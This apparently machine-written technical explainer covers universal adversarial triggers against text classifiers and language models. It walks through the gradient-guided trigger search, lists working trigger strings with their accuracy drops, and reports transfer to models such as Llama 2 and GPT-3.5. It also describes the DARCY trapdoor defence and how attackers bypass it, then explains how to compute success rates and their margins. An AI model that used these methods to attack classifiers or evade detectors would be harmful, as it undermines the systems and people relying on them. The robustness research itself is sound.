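The attacker chooses the label *ŷ*, such as "negative", and collects *n* texts from another class, such as positive reviews. The best trigger *t* has the lowest average loss, which for a classifier is

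L(*t*) = −(1/*n*) × Σ log *p*(*ŷ* | *t*; *xᵢ*)

Here *p*(*ŷ* | *t*; *xᵢ*) is the probability that the victim model gives the chosen label when the trigger precedes the *i*-th text. A review that the model now labels negative with 90% confidence adds about 0.1 to the sum, while one that it still labels positive with 99% confidence adds 4.6. A few reviews that the trigger fails to flip can keep the loss high, so the search favours words that work on nearly every review.

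### How the search works

SST contains about 16,000 different words, which would make about four trillion three-word triggers, far too many to test. Wallace and colleagues adapted a shortcut from *HotFlip* (2017), an attack on character-level classifiers that uses gradients to choose which character to swap for another. Their search has five steps:

1. Choose a length and fill the trigger with a neutral word, for example "the the the". Longer triggers do more damage, but shorter ones are harder to notice.
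2. Put the trigger in front of a batch of texts. For each trigger word, compute the gradient of the loss with respect to that word's vector, and average it over the batch.
3. Use this gradient to estimate, for every word in the vocabulary, how much the loss would change if that word took the current word's place.
4. Run the victim model on the most promising candidates, working through the trigger from left to right, and keep those that give the lowest actual loss.
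5. Repeat with further batches until the trigger stops improving.

The estimate in the third step is

change in loss ≈ (*e′* − *e*) · *g*

where *e* is the vector of the current word, *e′* the vector of the candidate and *g* the average gradient. This is a first-order approximation, which treats the loss as a straight slope around the current word.

A small example with invented numbers shows one replacement. Suppose that word vectors have only two numbers, that "the" has the vector (0.2, 0.1), and that the batch holds two positive reviews. The gradient is (−1.6, 0.2) for the first review and (−0.4, 0.8) for the second, so the average is (−1.0, 0.5). The vocabulary has four other words:

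| Candidate | Vector | Difference from "the" | Estimated change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| zoning | (0.7, −0.9) | (0.5, −1.0) | −1.00 |
| tapping | (1.0, −0.2) | (0.8, −0.3) | −0.95 |
| film | (0.4, 0.3) | (0.2, 0.2) | −0.10 |
| garden | (−0.5, −0.6) | (−0.7, −0.7) | +0.35 |

For "zoning", the estimate is 0.5 × (−1.0) + (−1.0) × 0.5 = −1.00. If the loss is now 2.0, the attacker expects it to fall to 1.00 with "zoning" and to 1.05 with "tapping". But word vectors lie far apart, so the slope at "the" may poorly predict the loss at another word. The attacker therefore runs the model with both candidates. If the actual loss is 1.6 with "zoning" and 1.3 with "tapping", the attacker puts "tapping" in the trigger.

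The estimate takes one short multiplication per word, so scoring the whole vocabulary takes less computation than running the victim model once. The runs in the fourth step take more, so the attacker limits them to the best candidates. Wallace and colleagues tested 20 candidates for each position on SST, which takes about 60 runs per batch for a three-word trigger.

The fourth step can be a beam search, but Wallace and colleagues found that this helped little or not at all for classifiers, and they kept only one partial trigger in their word-level attacks on SST and SNLI. Testing more candidates per position helped much more. Restarting the search from different random words gave about the same loss each time, which suggests that a model has many effective triggers.

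### Three words against a sentiment model

Wallace and colleagues attacked a BiLSTM with 86.4% accuracy on SST-2. They used a published list of sentiment words to exclude those words from the trigger, because putting "amazing" in front of a negative review would be a poor test. They searched for the trigger on the development set and measured accuracy on the test set, so the trigger had to work on sentences they had not used to choose it.

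To turn positive predictions negative, the search returned "zoning tapping fiennes", which cut accuracy on positive reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%. To turn negative predictions positive, it returned "comedy comedy blutarsky", which cut accuracy on negative reviews from 86.6% to 23.6%. Neither phrase expresses an opinion (Fiennes is the surname of two film actors and Blutarsky is a character in a film comedy), so readers would presumably still give the reviews their original labels.

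Longer triggers are much more effective. A one-word trigger lowered accuracy on positive reviews only to 46%, while a ten-word trigger lowered it to 13%. However, the sentences average fewer than 20 words, so putting ten more in front increases their average length by more than half.

Other researchers have rerun this search to compare it with their own methods. Song, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification*, did so with a two-layer LSTM, and Singla and colleagues with a BiLSTM. All three teams used three-word triggers on SST-2 and cite the same list of sentiment words to exclude.

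| Search run by | Trigger towards negative | Accuracy on positive reviews | Trigger towards positive | Accuracy on negative reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wallace and colleagues | zoning tapping fiennes | 86.2% → 29.1% | comedy comedy blutarsky | 86.6% → 23.6% |
| Song and colleagues | drown soggy timeout | 89.0% → 18.9% | vividly riveting soar | 82.6% → 9.1% |
| Singla and colleagues | worthless endurance useless | 93.6% → 9.6% | kid-empowerment hickenlooper enjoyable | 80.3% → 7.9% |

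The same method left three times as many positive reviews correctly classified in the first experiment as in the last. The experiments differ in both their victim models and their trigger words. "Worthless", "useless" and "enjoyable" are plainly sentiment words, so the exclusion of such words can't have worked as Singla and colleagues describe it, and "vividly riveting soar" also sounds like praise. Arockiaraj and colleagues, who mention no such exclusion, got "sucks lifeless lifeless". Interpreting a low accuracy therefore requires looking at the trigger itself, since the search does better when it can use words that express an opinion.

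Song and colleagues also tested how much the gradient contributes. They drew 256 random word sequences and kept the one that lowered accuracy the most. With three words, the best random sequence reduced accuracy to 49.2% on positive reviews and 32.8% on negative ones, compared with 18.9% and 9.1% for the gradient search. Much of the drop therefore comes from trying many strings and keeping the most damaging one, so reports of trigger results on SST should include this baseline.

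Their reruns also show that a longer trigger isn't always stronger. A five-word trigger cut accuracy on positive reviews to 10.7%, but an eight-word trigger cut it only to 15.5%. The search finds a good trigger, but not necessarily the best one of its length.

Wallace and colleagues also attacked a sentiment model that uses ELMo, a language model that computes each word's vector from the sentence around it. ELMo has no fixed table of word vectors to search, so they searched over characters. Adding the four-character string "u^{b" lowered accuracy on positive reviews from 89.1% to 51.5%, and adding "m&s~" lowered accuracy on negative reviews from 90.1% to 52.2%. The strings are meaningless, so they don't change the correct label, but a filter for odd spellings would catch them.

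### One word against inference models

On SNLI, Wallace and colleagues added a single word to the start of the hypothesis and left the premise unchanged. They searched for words that would fool both ESIM and decomposable attention by averaging the two models' gradients. They left a third model, a version of decomposable attention that uses ELMo, out of the search so they could test whether the words would fool it too.

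The paper's best-known result is that triggers cut accuracy on entailed pairs from 89.94% to 0.55%. Its abstract gives these numbers without naming the trigger word or the model, but readers can work out their source from the detailed results, which are in percentages. The second column shows the label that decomposable attention gave to most of the altered pairs, and the last column shows the mean of the three models.

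| Word added | Usual prediction | ESIM | Decomposable attention | Decomposable attention with ELMo | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | entailment | 89.49 | 89.46 | 90.88 | 89.94 |
| nobody | contradiction | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.23 |
| never | contradiction | 0.50 | 1.07 | 0.15 | 0.57 |
| sad | neutral | 1.51 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.91 |
| scared | neutral | 1.13 | 0.74 | 1.01 | 0.96 |
| championship | neutral | 0.83 | 0.06 | 0.77 | 0.55 |

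The starting figure, 89.94%, is the mean over the three models ((89.49 + 89.46 + 90.88) / 3). The final figure, 0.55%, matches the mean for one trigger, "championship" ((0.83 + 0.06 + 0.77) / 3). Another trigger, "nobody", had a stronger effect, leaving only 0.23%, and the mean over all five words is 0.64%.

The choice doesn't change the conclusion, because every one of these words ruins accuracy on entailed pairs, but it does matter to anyone trying to reproduce the number. A researcher who attacks ESIM alone with "nobody" should expect accuracy to fall from 89.49% to 0.03%, or one correct answer in roughly 3,300 entailed pairs. The headline number covers only entailment. Accuracy also fell heavily on neutral pairs, but much less on contradictions.

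These trigger words work because of SNLI's annotation artifacts. Wallace and colleagues ranked every word in the dataset by its pointwise mutual information with each label, the measure Gururangan and colleagues had used. Most of the trigger words ranked near the top for the label they produce, and "nobody" ranked highest for contradiction.

They then took trigger words directly from this ranking instead of searching for them. Adding "no", "tv" or "naked" to entailed hypotheses reduced the accuracy of the decomposable attention model to 2.26%, 1.45% and 3.77% respectively. An attacker with the training data can therefore find triggers by counting words, without access to the model.

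Random words lower accuracy on entailed pairs just as much as triggers found by search. In the rerun by Song and colleagues, the best of 256 random three-word sequences reduced ESIM's accuracy on these pairs to 0.36%, and the best five-word sequence reduced it to 0.00%. Because almost any attack achieves near-zero accuracy on entailment, that result is weak evidence that a new attack is good, and SST is the better test of a search method.

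Part of the drop in accuracy may also occur because the trigger changes the correct label. Putting "nobody" in front of a hypothesis can change its meaning, and *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (2025) found that negation triggers of this kind reversed the meaning of claims in a fact-checking dataset.

### Finding triggers without any data

The search needs labelled texts, which an attacker may not have. Singla and colleagues replace them with texts extracted from the model. To imitate positive reviews, for example, they begin with a row of "the" and use the same gradient estimate to swap in words that raise the model's confidence in "positive". One of the resulting texts begins "energizes energizes captivated energizes enthrall". The researchers call these texts class impressions and make many by varying the length and the starting words. They then run the ordinary trigger search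 on the impressions.

On SST, triggers built from 300 impressions were about as strong as those built from roughly 900 real development sentences. Adding "useless endurance useless" to positive reviews reduced accuracy from 93.6% to 9.6%, the same drop caused by the real-data trigger, "worthless endurance useless". On negative reviews, accuracy fell from 80.3% to 8.1% with the impression-based trigger and to 7.9% with the real-data trigger.

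On SNLI, the impressions make no sense to a reader. One hypothesis for entailment begins "civilization va physical supersonic". Yet both kinds of search found the trigger "nobody", which reduced ESIM's accuracy on entailed pairs to 0.06%. The method worked equally well when the researchers generated only hypotheses, and words such as "zebras" and "monkeys" reduced accuracy to less than 1%. This agrees with other evidence that these models have learned to associate single hypothesis words with labels.

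Singla and colleagues motivate their method with commercial services such as Google's, which let customers query a sentiment model but keep the training data private. The method doesn't fit that case well because it needs gradients and these services return scores, so an attacker would need a transfer-based attack instead. Their method suits a model that anyone can download but whose training data is private.

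### Triggers that read like English

A simple check for rare words would stop the trigger "zoning tapping fiennes". Song and colleagues point out that its three words occur an average of 14 times each in the SST training data, compared with 6,700 for the words of ordinary inputs.

An attacker can get more natural triggers by searching over the input of a text generator. The generator, trained on a large collection of English sentences, turns a list of random numbers into a phrase. The attacker puts the phrase in front of a batch of texts, computes how the classifier's loss depends on the numbers, and changes them to raise the loss. The numbers have to stay within a fixed distance of their starting values, because the generator produces bad English if they move too far.

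Song and colleagues repeat this from 256 starting points and choose the phrase with the lowest value of

accuracy under the trigger + 0.05 × GPT-2 loss

where the GPT-2 loss measures how unlikely the phrase is according to the language model GPT-2. A phrase may thus cost the attacker five percentage points of accuracy for each unit by which it lowers that loss.

The results on SST-2, next to those of the original search on the same LSTM, are as follows.

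| Reviews attacked | Words | Natural trigger | Accuracy | Accuracy with original search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 3 | but neither the | 43.0% | 18.9% |
| Positive | 8 | the accident forced the empty windows shut down | 27.0% | 15.5% |
| Negative | 3 | combined energy efficiency | 20.0% | 9.1% |
| Negative | 8 | will deliver a deeply affected children from parents | 8.6% | 2.9% |

Natural triggers are weaker in every row, by 6 to 24 points. Most of this loss must come from restricting the search to what the generator can produce, because the final selection barely weakens the triggers. When Song and colleagues left out the GPT-2 term, accuracy under their eight-word triggers was less than a point lower. On entailed SNLI pairs, where nearly any trigger works, "he was jailed" reduced accuracy to 0.06%.

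The new attack produces more natural text than the original attack, but its text is still less natural than real text. Crowd workers comparing triggers side by side preferred the new kind 78% of the time and the original kind 11%. When they judged texts one by one, they called 44% of the new attack's texts natural, compared with 23% of the original attack's and 83% of real texts. The new triggers would get past a rare-word filter more easily, but a reader would still notice something wrong about half the time.

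### Transfer to other models

On SNLI, triggers transfer almost perfectly to a model that was not used to find them, which makes them more of a threat. Wallace and colleagues searched for triggers using two other models, but each of the five words left the ELMo version of decomposable attention with about 1% accuracy or less on entailed pairs. This model is closely related to one of the two they used, and all three were trained on the same data. If a trigger exploits an artifact in the data, it should work on any model that has learned the artifact.

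Transfer on sentiment analysis is less reliable. Song and colleagues tested natural triggers from their LSTM on BERT, and triggers from BERT on the LSTM. They also tested transfer in both directions between an LSTM trained on SST and one trained on the longer IMDB reviews. The table shows the accuracy drop on the receiving model in percentage points.

| Trigger found on | Tried on | Positive reviews | Negative reviews |
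|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, SST | BERT, SST | 13.9 | 51.2 |
| BERT, SST | LSTM, SST | 41.3 | 25.3 |
| LSTM, SST | LSTM, IMDB | 28.9 | 18.1 |
| LSTM, IMDB | LSTM, SST | 33.7 | 30.1 |

The same kind of trigger lowered the SST LSTM's accuracy by 46 to 74 points when the researchers searched on that model directly. The drop also depends heavily on whether the trigger targets positive or negative reviews. BERT kept about 79% accuracy on positive reviews but only 40% on negative ones, so testing only one class could have made it look either robust or fragile.

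Singla and colleagues applied their data-free triggers from one BiLSTM to another that used ELMo, and its accuracy fell from 86.2% to 32% on positive reviews and from 86.9% to 35% on negative ones. Accuracy fell further than when Wallace and colleagues attacked their own ELMo model directly with four characters. But the trigger for positive reviews was "useless endurance useless", and "useless" should influence any sentiment model.

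Later researchers looked for triggers using a general language model that had not yet been adapted to a task. *Exploring the Universal Vulnerability of Prompt-based Learning Paradigm* (2022) reports that such triggers fool prompt-based classifiers, which get a label by having the language model fill a blank in a template. Triggers found on RoBERTa-large, a successor of BERT, also fooled classifiers built on BERT-large. But triggers from the general model did barely better than random ones against ordinary fine-tuned classifiers, probably because fine-tuning changes the model's internal representation of a text so much that the trigger loses its effect.

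Similar strings work on generative models. *LinkPrompt* (2024) found triggers on RoBERTa-large that read more naturally and also misled Llama 2 and GPT-3.5-turbo. *Universal Adversarial Suffixes Using Calibrated Gumbel–Softmax Relaxation* (2025) describes suffixes of 4 to 10 tokens that transfer between models and lower accuracy on both sentiment analysis and inference. In *FlipJev*, Liu, Wang and Xiao (2026) attacked a commercial model that chooses among fixed answers. One suffix per dataset changed the model's decision on 43% of new documents.

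### Detecting triggers with planted words

In *A Sweet Rabbit Hole by DARCY*, Le, Park and Lee (2020) compared triggers with attacks on single inputs, allowing each attack two words per sentence. They attacked a convolutional network once towards each label. On SST, TextFooler reduced accuracy to 66% and 34%, while a fixed two-word trigger reduced it to 3% and 0.2%. When they discarded altered texts that a sentence encoder scored as too different from the original, the trigger still reduced accuracy to between 28% and 30%.

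The comparison favours the trigger, because TextFooler has to replace words with near-synonyms, while the trigger can add any word, such as "charming" in front of a negative review. Still, the comparison shows why triggers were considered worth a separate defence.

Their defence, DARCY, uses the fact that the trigger search follows the gradient to whatever lowers the loss most easily. The defender plants an easy solution for it to find:

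1. For each label, choose some words as trapdoors. In their example, "queen gambit" is a trapdoor for the positive label.
2. Add the trapdoor to some training texts with the other label, mark these texts as positive, and train the model on them along with the normal data. The model learns that "queen gambit" means positive.
3. Train a second, smaller network on the model's last layer to recognise texts that contain a trapdoor or something close to it.

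An attacker who runs the usual search will then tend to find a trapdoor or a similar word, and the second network will flag every text that contains it.

With five trapdoors per label, DARCY caught 99.3% to 100% of the texts with triggers on SST, depending on the victim model, and wrongly flagged 0.8% to 2.4% of normal texts. A simpler defence, which runs the trigger search several times and trains a detector on the results, caught only 37% on a recurrent network. Le and colleagues explain that SST contains many artifacts and that this detector had not seen all of them, which fits the earlier finding that a model has many effective triggers.

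These rates apply when the attacker doesn't know about the trapdoors. Le and colleagues also tested an attacker who ignores the 20 best candidates at each step of the search. One trapdoor per label then caught 2% to 40% of the altered texts on SST, while five per label caught 72% to 89%. When the attacker had full access to the detector and could search for triggers that avoid it, detection fell sharply however many trapdoors the model had.

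Peng, He and colleagues (2024), in *Bypassing DARCY Defense*, built such an attack by choosing triggers that affect the detector much as ordinary text does, and DARCY caught a much smaller share of them. DARCY's detection rate is therefore informative only with a description of the attacker. The near-perfect figures apply to an attacker who uses the 2019 search unchanged.

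## Computing the success figures

After an attack, the researcher knows three things about each test input: its true label and the model's predictions before and after the attack. All the usual figures are ratios of counts based on these facts, and most confusion about them comes from the choice of denominator.

Let N be the number of test inputs, R the number that the victim model classifies correctly before the attack, and S the number of those R inputs on which the attack succeeds.

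| Figure | Formula | Denominator |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | R / N | All test inputs |
| Accuracy under attack | (R − S) / N | All test inputs |
| Accuracy drop | clean accuracy − accuracy under attack | All test inputs |
| Attack success rate | S / R | Inputs classified correctly at first |
| Targeted success rate | T / A | Inputs attacked towards one chosen label |

In the last row, A is the number of inputs that the attacker tries to move to a chosen label, and T is the number that end up with that label. A should exclude inputs whose true label is the chosen one, because predicting that label for them is correct. The formulas also assume that the attacker skips inputs the model already gets wrong.

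### One run, several percentages

TextAttack's *What is an adversarial attack in NLP?* gives the counts for a small run of DeepWordBug, which changes characters within words, against an LSTM trained on the Rotten Tomatoes reviews. The LSTM misclassified 43 of the 200 inputs before the attack began. The library skipped those and attacked the other 157, changing the prediction on 128 and failing on 29.

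- Clean accuracy: 157 / 200 = 78.5%
- Attack success rate: 128 / 157 = 81.5%
- Accuracy under attack: 29 / 200 = 14.5%
- Accuracy drop: 78.5 − 14.5 = 64 percentage points

Any two of the first three figures determine the third, because

accuracy under attack = clean accuracy × (1 − attack success rate)

Here, 0.785 × (1 − 0.815) = 0.145. Rearranging this equation gives the success rate when a paper reports only accuracies, which is how the earlier success rates for TextFooler and BERT-Attack on SNLI were calculated.

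Other denominators give the same run a different "success rate". Dividing the 128 successes by all 200 inputs gives 64%, which is the accuracy drop. Subtracting accuracy under attack from 100% gives 85.5%, which counts as successes the 43 errors that the model made without the attack. Calculated that way, an attack that never succeeds would still score 50% against a model that gets half its inputs wrong. *Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning with Adversarial Perturbations for Defending Word Substitution-based Attacks* (2021) counts only correctly classified inputs because clean accuracy would otherwise confound the result.

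Authors don't always say which version of the success rate they use. Li and colleagues call it the "counter-part" of accuracy under attack, which could mean either S / R or 100% minus that accuracy. For BERT-Attack on SNLI, the two readings give similar figures, 91.7% and 92.6%, because BERT classifies 89.4% of the unaltered pairs correctly. For the LSTM, which has lower clean accuracy, they are four percentage points apart.

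The names of these figures also vary. HEART library's *Evaluation Metrics*, a guide for people who test image models, uses "robust" performance for results on all inputs and "adversarial" performance for results on those the model first got right. In the 200-input run, these would be 14.5% (29 / 200) and 18.5% (29 / 157). The guide suggests subtracting either one from clean accuracy, but 78.5 − 18.5 = 60 is not a share of any group of inputs, because 78.5% is out of all 200 inputs and 18.5% is out of the 157 the model first got right.

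Researchers must also decide how to treat successes that break a rule. *Efficient Combinatorial Optimization for Word-level Adversarial Textual Attack* (2021) counts an altered text as a failure if more than 25% of its words have changed. Suppose 18 of the 128 successes broke such a rule. Counting them as failures gives 110 / 157 = 70.1%, while removing them from the data gives 110 / 139 = 79.1%. Researchers face the same choice when readers find that an altered text no longer fits its label.

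To interpret a targeted success rate, readers also need the share of inputs that the model gave the target label before the attack. When Wallace and colleagues put the trigger word "sad" in front of entailed SNLI hypotheses, the decomposable attention model labelled 94.19% of the pairs neutral, the intended wrong answer, and 5.31% contradiction. It was therefore wrong on 99.5% of the pairs. It had labelled 8.58% of them neutral before the attack, so the trigger raised that share by about 86 percentage points.

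### Net and gross changes

The equation above fails for universal triggers. An attacker who searches separately for each input can skip the ones the model already gets wrong, but a universal trigger goes in front of every input, and some wrong predictions become right. For example, a trigger that pushes predictions towards "negative" may correct the prediction for a negative review that the model had classified as positive.

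With a trigger, the equation needs a second term:

accuracy with trigger = clean accuracy × (1 − success rate) + (1 − clean accuracy) × correction rate

where the correction rate is the share of initially wrong predictions that become right. Suppose a trigger flipped the same 128 correct predictions in the 200-input run but also corrected 20 of the 43 wrong ones. Accuracy would be 49 / 200 = 24.5% instead of 14.5%. Anyone who used the simpler equation would calculate a success rate of 68.8%, although the trigger still succeeded on 81.5% of the inputs that the model had got right.

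The same problem arises with adversarial texts that someone prepared in advance against other models. Asante, Chowdhury and Li (2025), in *Decomposed Trust*, tested compressed language models on AdvGLUE++, a ready-made collection of altered inputs for tasks that include SST-2. They define the accuracy drop as

Δ = (1/*N*) × Σ ( 1[*f*(*xᵢ*) = *yᵢ*] − 1[*f*(*xᵢ′*) = *yᵢ*] )

where 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. An input adds +1 to the sum if the model's prediction goes from right to wrong, −1 if it goes from wrong to right, and 0 if it stays right or stays wrong. The drop is therefore a net figure, and gains on some inputs cancel losses on others.

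A drop in accuracy also cannot exceed clean accuracy. Asante and colleagues found that compression generally improved adversarial robustness, but if compression also lowers clean accuracy, a smaller drop may partly reflect the lower starting accuracy. Reporting the success rate alongside the drop would help to distinguish this effect from a gain in robustness.

In the following invented example, two triggers lower accuracy by the same amount on 1,000 inputs.

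| | Trigger A | Trigger B |
|---|---|---|
| Right before, right after | 800 | 730 |
| Right before, wrong after | 50 | 120 |
| Wrong before, right after | 0 | 70 |
| Wrong before, wrong after | 150 | 80 |
| Clean accuracy | 85% | 85% |
| Accuracy with trigger | 80% | 80% |
| Success rate | 5.9% | 14.1% |

Both triggers lowered the model's accuracy by five points, but B changed whether the model was right on 190 inputs, while A did so on only 50. Accuracy alone does not show this difference, so a researcher has to compare the model's prediction on each input before and after the attack.

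*Are You Sure?* (2023), which studies what happens when a user challenges a language model's answer, reports the net change in accuracy along with the probability that the model changes a right answer and the probability that it changes a wrong one. For a trigger, the first probability is the untargeted success rate. The second equals the correction rate on SST-2, which has only two labels, so a changed wrong answer must be right. It can differ from the correction rate on SNLI, where the model can switch from one wrong label to the other.

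Such moves between wrong labels happen in practice. When Wallace and colleagues added "joyously" to SNLI hypotheses that contradict their premises, the accuracy of decomposable attention fell from 84.80% to 70.93%, a drop of about 14 points. Neutral predictions rose from 10.10% to 29.04%, so at least 18.9% of the pairs changed label. Wrong predictions of entailment fell from 5.10% to 0.03%, which accounts for the five points by which the rise in neutral predictions exceeds the drop in accuracy. The true share of changed labels could be higher, because changes in opposite directions cancel out here too.

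*The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) describes the same problem in current language models. When researchers add irrelevant text to a question, overall accuracy can stay steady even though some answers flip. Readers could see this if papers published the four counts in the table above or, preferably, the individual predictions.

### What a success rate leaves out

An attacker who may rewrite a whole sentence, or try a million versions of it, will nearly always succeed. Researchers therefore report what each success cost and how much it changed the text. Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020), in *Searching for a Search Method*, used four such measures:

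- The number of queries stands in for running time, and for the money and attention that an attack on a real service would cost.
- The share of words changed shows how heavily the attacker edited the text.
- Sentence-encoder similarity estimates how much of the original meaning survives. Many papers use the Universal Sentence Encoder and call the score USE.
- The change in perplexity shows how much less natural the text has become according to a language model, in this case GPT-2.

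Perplexity is

exp( −(1/*m*) × Σ log *p*(*wᵢ* | earlier words) )

for a text of *m* words. If the language model gave every word a probability of 1/50, the perplexity would be 50. A rise of 100% means that the words have become half as probable on average.

The table shows how four search methods performed against BERT on the Rotten Tomatoes reviews. All four used substitutes from WordNet and the same constraints.

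| Search | Success rate | Queries | Words changed | Similarity | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy, by importance | 54.0% | 40 | 14.6% | 0.840 | 146% |
| Beam search, keeping eight versions | 65.8% | 303 | 10.1% | 0.866 | 102% |
| Genetic | 65.6% | 1,063 | 12.3% | 0.854 | 125% |
| Particle swarm | 65.4% | 2,078 | 16.1% | 0.839 | 188% |

The last three have equal success rates, but the particle swarm used about seven times as many queries as the beam search, changed more words and produced text that was much less natural.

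Constraints can affect the success rate far more than the search method does. With one greedy search against BERT on SNLI, Yoo and colleagues got a success rate of 19.8% using substitutes from counter-fitted word vectors, 49.6% using WordNet and 87.3% using HowNet. TextFooler's word-ranking method, which they also tested with substitutes from counter-fitted vectors, succeeded on 18.5% of the inputs. TextFooler itself had reached 95.5% with the same kind of victim model and the same source of substitutes. Much of that gap probably comes from Yoo and colleagues' stricter similarity rules. Both figures are correct, but they describe BERT's robustness to different sets of permitted changes.

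The four label-only attacks that Chen and colleagues list for SNLI also succeeded equally often, each leaving BERT with 1.3% accuracy after 1,000 queries, but their similarity scores range from 0.35 to 0.54. Attacks of this kind usually start by finding any altered text that fools the model, then use the remaining queries to bring it closer to the original. That would explain why only the similarity scores differ.

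### Denominators of the other measures

These measures have denominators too, and papers often don't state them. Chen and colleagues report that their attack changes 5.1% of an SNLI input, compared with 12.4% for BERT-Attack and 18.5% for TextFooler. All three attacks edited only the hypothesis, which averages about eight words, so changing one word changes about 12% of it. The 5.1% must therefore be a share of the premise and hypothesis together. On that basis, BERT-Attack's figure would be about 4%, which is below Chen and colleagues' figure rather than more than twice as high. If their similarity scores also cover both sentences, the unchanged premise raises the scores.

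Sentence similarity has two common scales. Chen and colleagues report the cosine of the angle between two sentence vectors, and Yoo and colleagues report angular similarity, which is 1 − angle/π. A cosine of 0.90 corresponds to an angular similarity of 0.86, so a threshold of 0.90 is stricter on the angular scale.

An average over successful attacks leaves out failed attempts, which often use the most queries. In TextAttack's 200-input run, the successful attacks used 32.7 queries on average and changed 15.5% of the words, or about three words in a 19-word text. (The documentation calls all 157 attacks successful in this passage, but its own counts show 128 successes and 29 failures.) If each failure had used 60 queries, the average over all 157 attempts would be 37.7.

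Leaving failures out of the average number of edits can also make a stronger attack look worse. If one attack succeeds only on easy inputs and another also succeeds on hard ones, which need more edits, the second will have a higher average even if it needs no more edits than the first on the easy inputs. Yoo and colleagues avoided this by comparing text quality only on inputs where every search method had succeeded.

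### Budget curves

A success rate also depends on how many queries the attacker is allowed. Liang and colleagues gave label-only attacks 100 queries per input, and the attacks succeeded on about a quarter of SNLI pairs against BERT. The four label-only attacks in Chen and colleagues' table had 1,000 queries and left almost no pairs correctly classified. The experiments may differ in other ways, but the tenfold higher limit is probably the main reason for such a large gap.

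Query limits matter in practice because queries cost money and attract attention. *A Simple Yet Efficient Method for Adversarial Word-Substitute Attack* (2022) estimates that one adversarial example against a cloud service might cost $0.50 to $1, at a time when the best attacks needed hundreds or thousands of queries. *TextHacker* (2022) notes that a service can block a user who sends too many requests in a short time.

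A curve of success against the number of queries avoids having to choose one limit. If *qᵢ* is the number of queries that the attack needed on input *i*, with *qᵢ* infinite for a failure, then

success rate at limit *b* = (number of attacked inputs with *qᵢ* ≤ *b*) / (number of attacked inputs)

A researcher who records *qᵢ* can draw the whole curve from one run with a high limit, as long as the attack doesn't adjust its search to the limit. The curve never falls as *b* grows.

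Suppose we run two attacks on the same ten inputs. The quick attack succeeds on six of them, after 9, 11, 14, 18, 22 and 30 queries. The slow attack succeeds on nine, after 60, 75, 90, 120, 150, 300, 400, 700 and 900 queries.

| Query limit | Quick attack | Slow attack |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 40% | 0% |
| 50 | 60% | 0% |
| 100 | 60% | 30% |
| 500 | 60% | 70% |
| 1,000 | 60% | 90% |

The quick attack looks twice as strong as the slow one if they are tested only at 100 queries, but weaker if they are tested only at 1,000.

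Yoo and colleagues found real curves that cross like this. On two sets of reviews, attacks that rank the words first did well within a few queries, but greedy and beam searches without a ranking step overtook them when allowed more queries. Because ranking uses one query per word, attacks that took the words in random order did better at the smallest query limits. On SNLI, ranking often didn't make up for the queries it used, probably because there are so few words to rank.

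*TextHacker* reports that, on long film reviews, the genetic and particle-swarm attacks did poorly with up to 2,000 queries but improved rapidly with more. *BufferSearch* (2023) also varies the query limit, but reports the number of adversarial examples found. Readers can compare that number across studies only if they know how many inputs the attacker tried.

The success rate also rises with the number of tries when each try is random. If each try works with probability *p*, then at least one of *K* independent tries works with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*, as Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement*.

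Another curve plots success against the size of the permitted edit. With Wallace and colleagues' sentiment triggers, the first word lowered the model's accuracy on positive reviews by 40 points, the next two together lowered it by 17 more, and another seven lowered it by 16 more. Reporting only the ten-word result would hide how much of the damage a single word can do. Li and colleagues varied how many substitutes BERT-Attack could consider for each word and found that success also rose with the number of substitutes, while similarity fell by less than 2%.

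### Sampling error

The 157 attacked inputs are a sample, and another 157 reviews would have given a somewhat different success rate. For a proportion *p* measured on *n* inputs, the standard error is

√( *p*(1 − *p*) / *n* )

and the 95% margin is about 1.96 times that. In TextAttack's run, the standard error is √(0.815 × 0.185 / 157) = 0.031, so the success rate of 81.5% has a margin of about 6 points either way. The number *n* must match the denominator of the figure. Accuracy under attack uses all 200 inputs, and its 14.5% has a margin of about 5 points.

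Halving the margin takes four times as many inputs. At the same success rate, 1,000 attacked inputs would give a margin of 2.4 points, and a margin of 2 points would need about 1,450. Yoo and colleagues used a sample of 500 reviews for the results in the table of search methods above, so the 0.4-point difference between beam search and particle swarm is no evidence that either succeeds more often.

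The formula works badly near 0% and 100%. For ESIM's 0.03% accuracy on about 3,300 entailed pairs with "nobody", it gives a range that extends below zero. The Wilson interval, a standard alternative for proportions, gives about 0.005% to 0.17%.

For a universal trigger, the margin of the accuracy drop depends on the gross changes. If *b* predictions go from right to wrong and *c* go from wrong to right, the standard error of the drop is

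√( *b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)² / *N* ) / *N*

In the earlier example of two triggers that each lower accuracy by five points, the margin is 1.4 points for trigger A and 2.7 for trigger B. The accuracies and the 1,000 inputs are the same for both triggers, so readers can't calculate either margin from the accuracies alone.

Readers should also check what a "±" stands for. Chen and colleagues report accuracy under attack on SNLI as 2.03% (±0.54), where 0.54 is a standard error from ten subsets of the data. The 95% margin is at least twice as large, a little over one percentage point. All of these formulas account only for variation from the choice of inputs. Results can also vary because genetic and particle-swarm attacks make random choices and a retrained victim model behaves slightly differently. Measuring those effects takes repeated runs.

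### Choosing and reporting on the same data

Trying many triggers on a dataset and reporting the best result on the same data tends to overstate that trigger's success rate, because it scored highest partly by chance. A larger sample does not remove this bias.

Suppose an attacker tries 256 random triggers, each of which would reduce accuracy to exactly 50% on an unlimited set of positive reviews. The SST-2 development set has 444 positive sentences, so each measured accuracy has a standard error of 2.4 points. If the errors were independent, the lowest of the 256 results would typically be about 43%. The trigger the attacker reported would therefore appear seven points stronger than it is, and accuracy would return to about 50% on new sentences. The actual bias would be smaller because all the triggers are tested on the same sentences, so their errors are partly correlated.

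The remedy is to choose the trigger on one set and report its effect on another, as Wallace and colleagues did with the development and test sets. Researchers who use the GLUE version of SST-2 have no test labels, so they would have to split the 872 development sentences or search on training data. Splitting makes the estimate less precise. At an accuracy of 29%, the margin of error rises from 4.2 points on the 444 positive sentences to 6.0 points on half of them.

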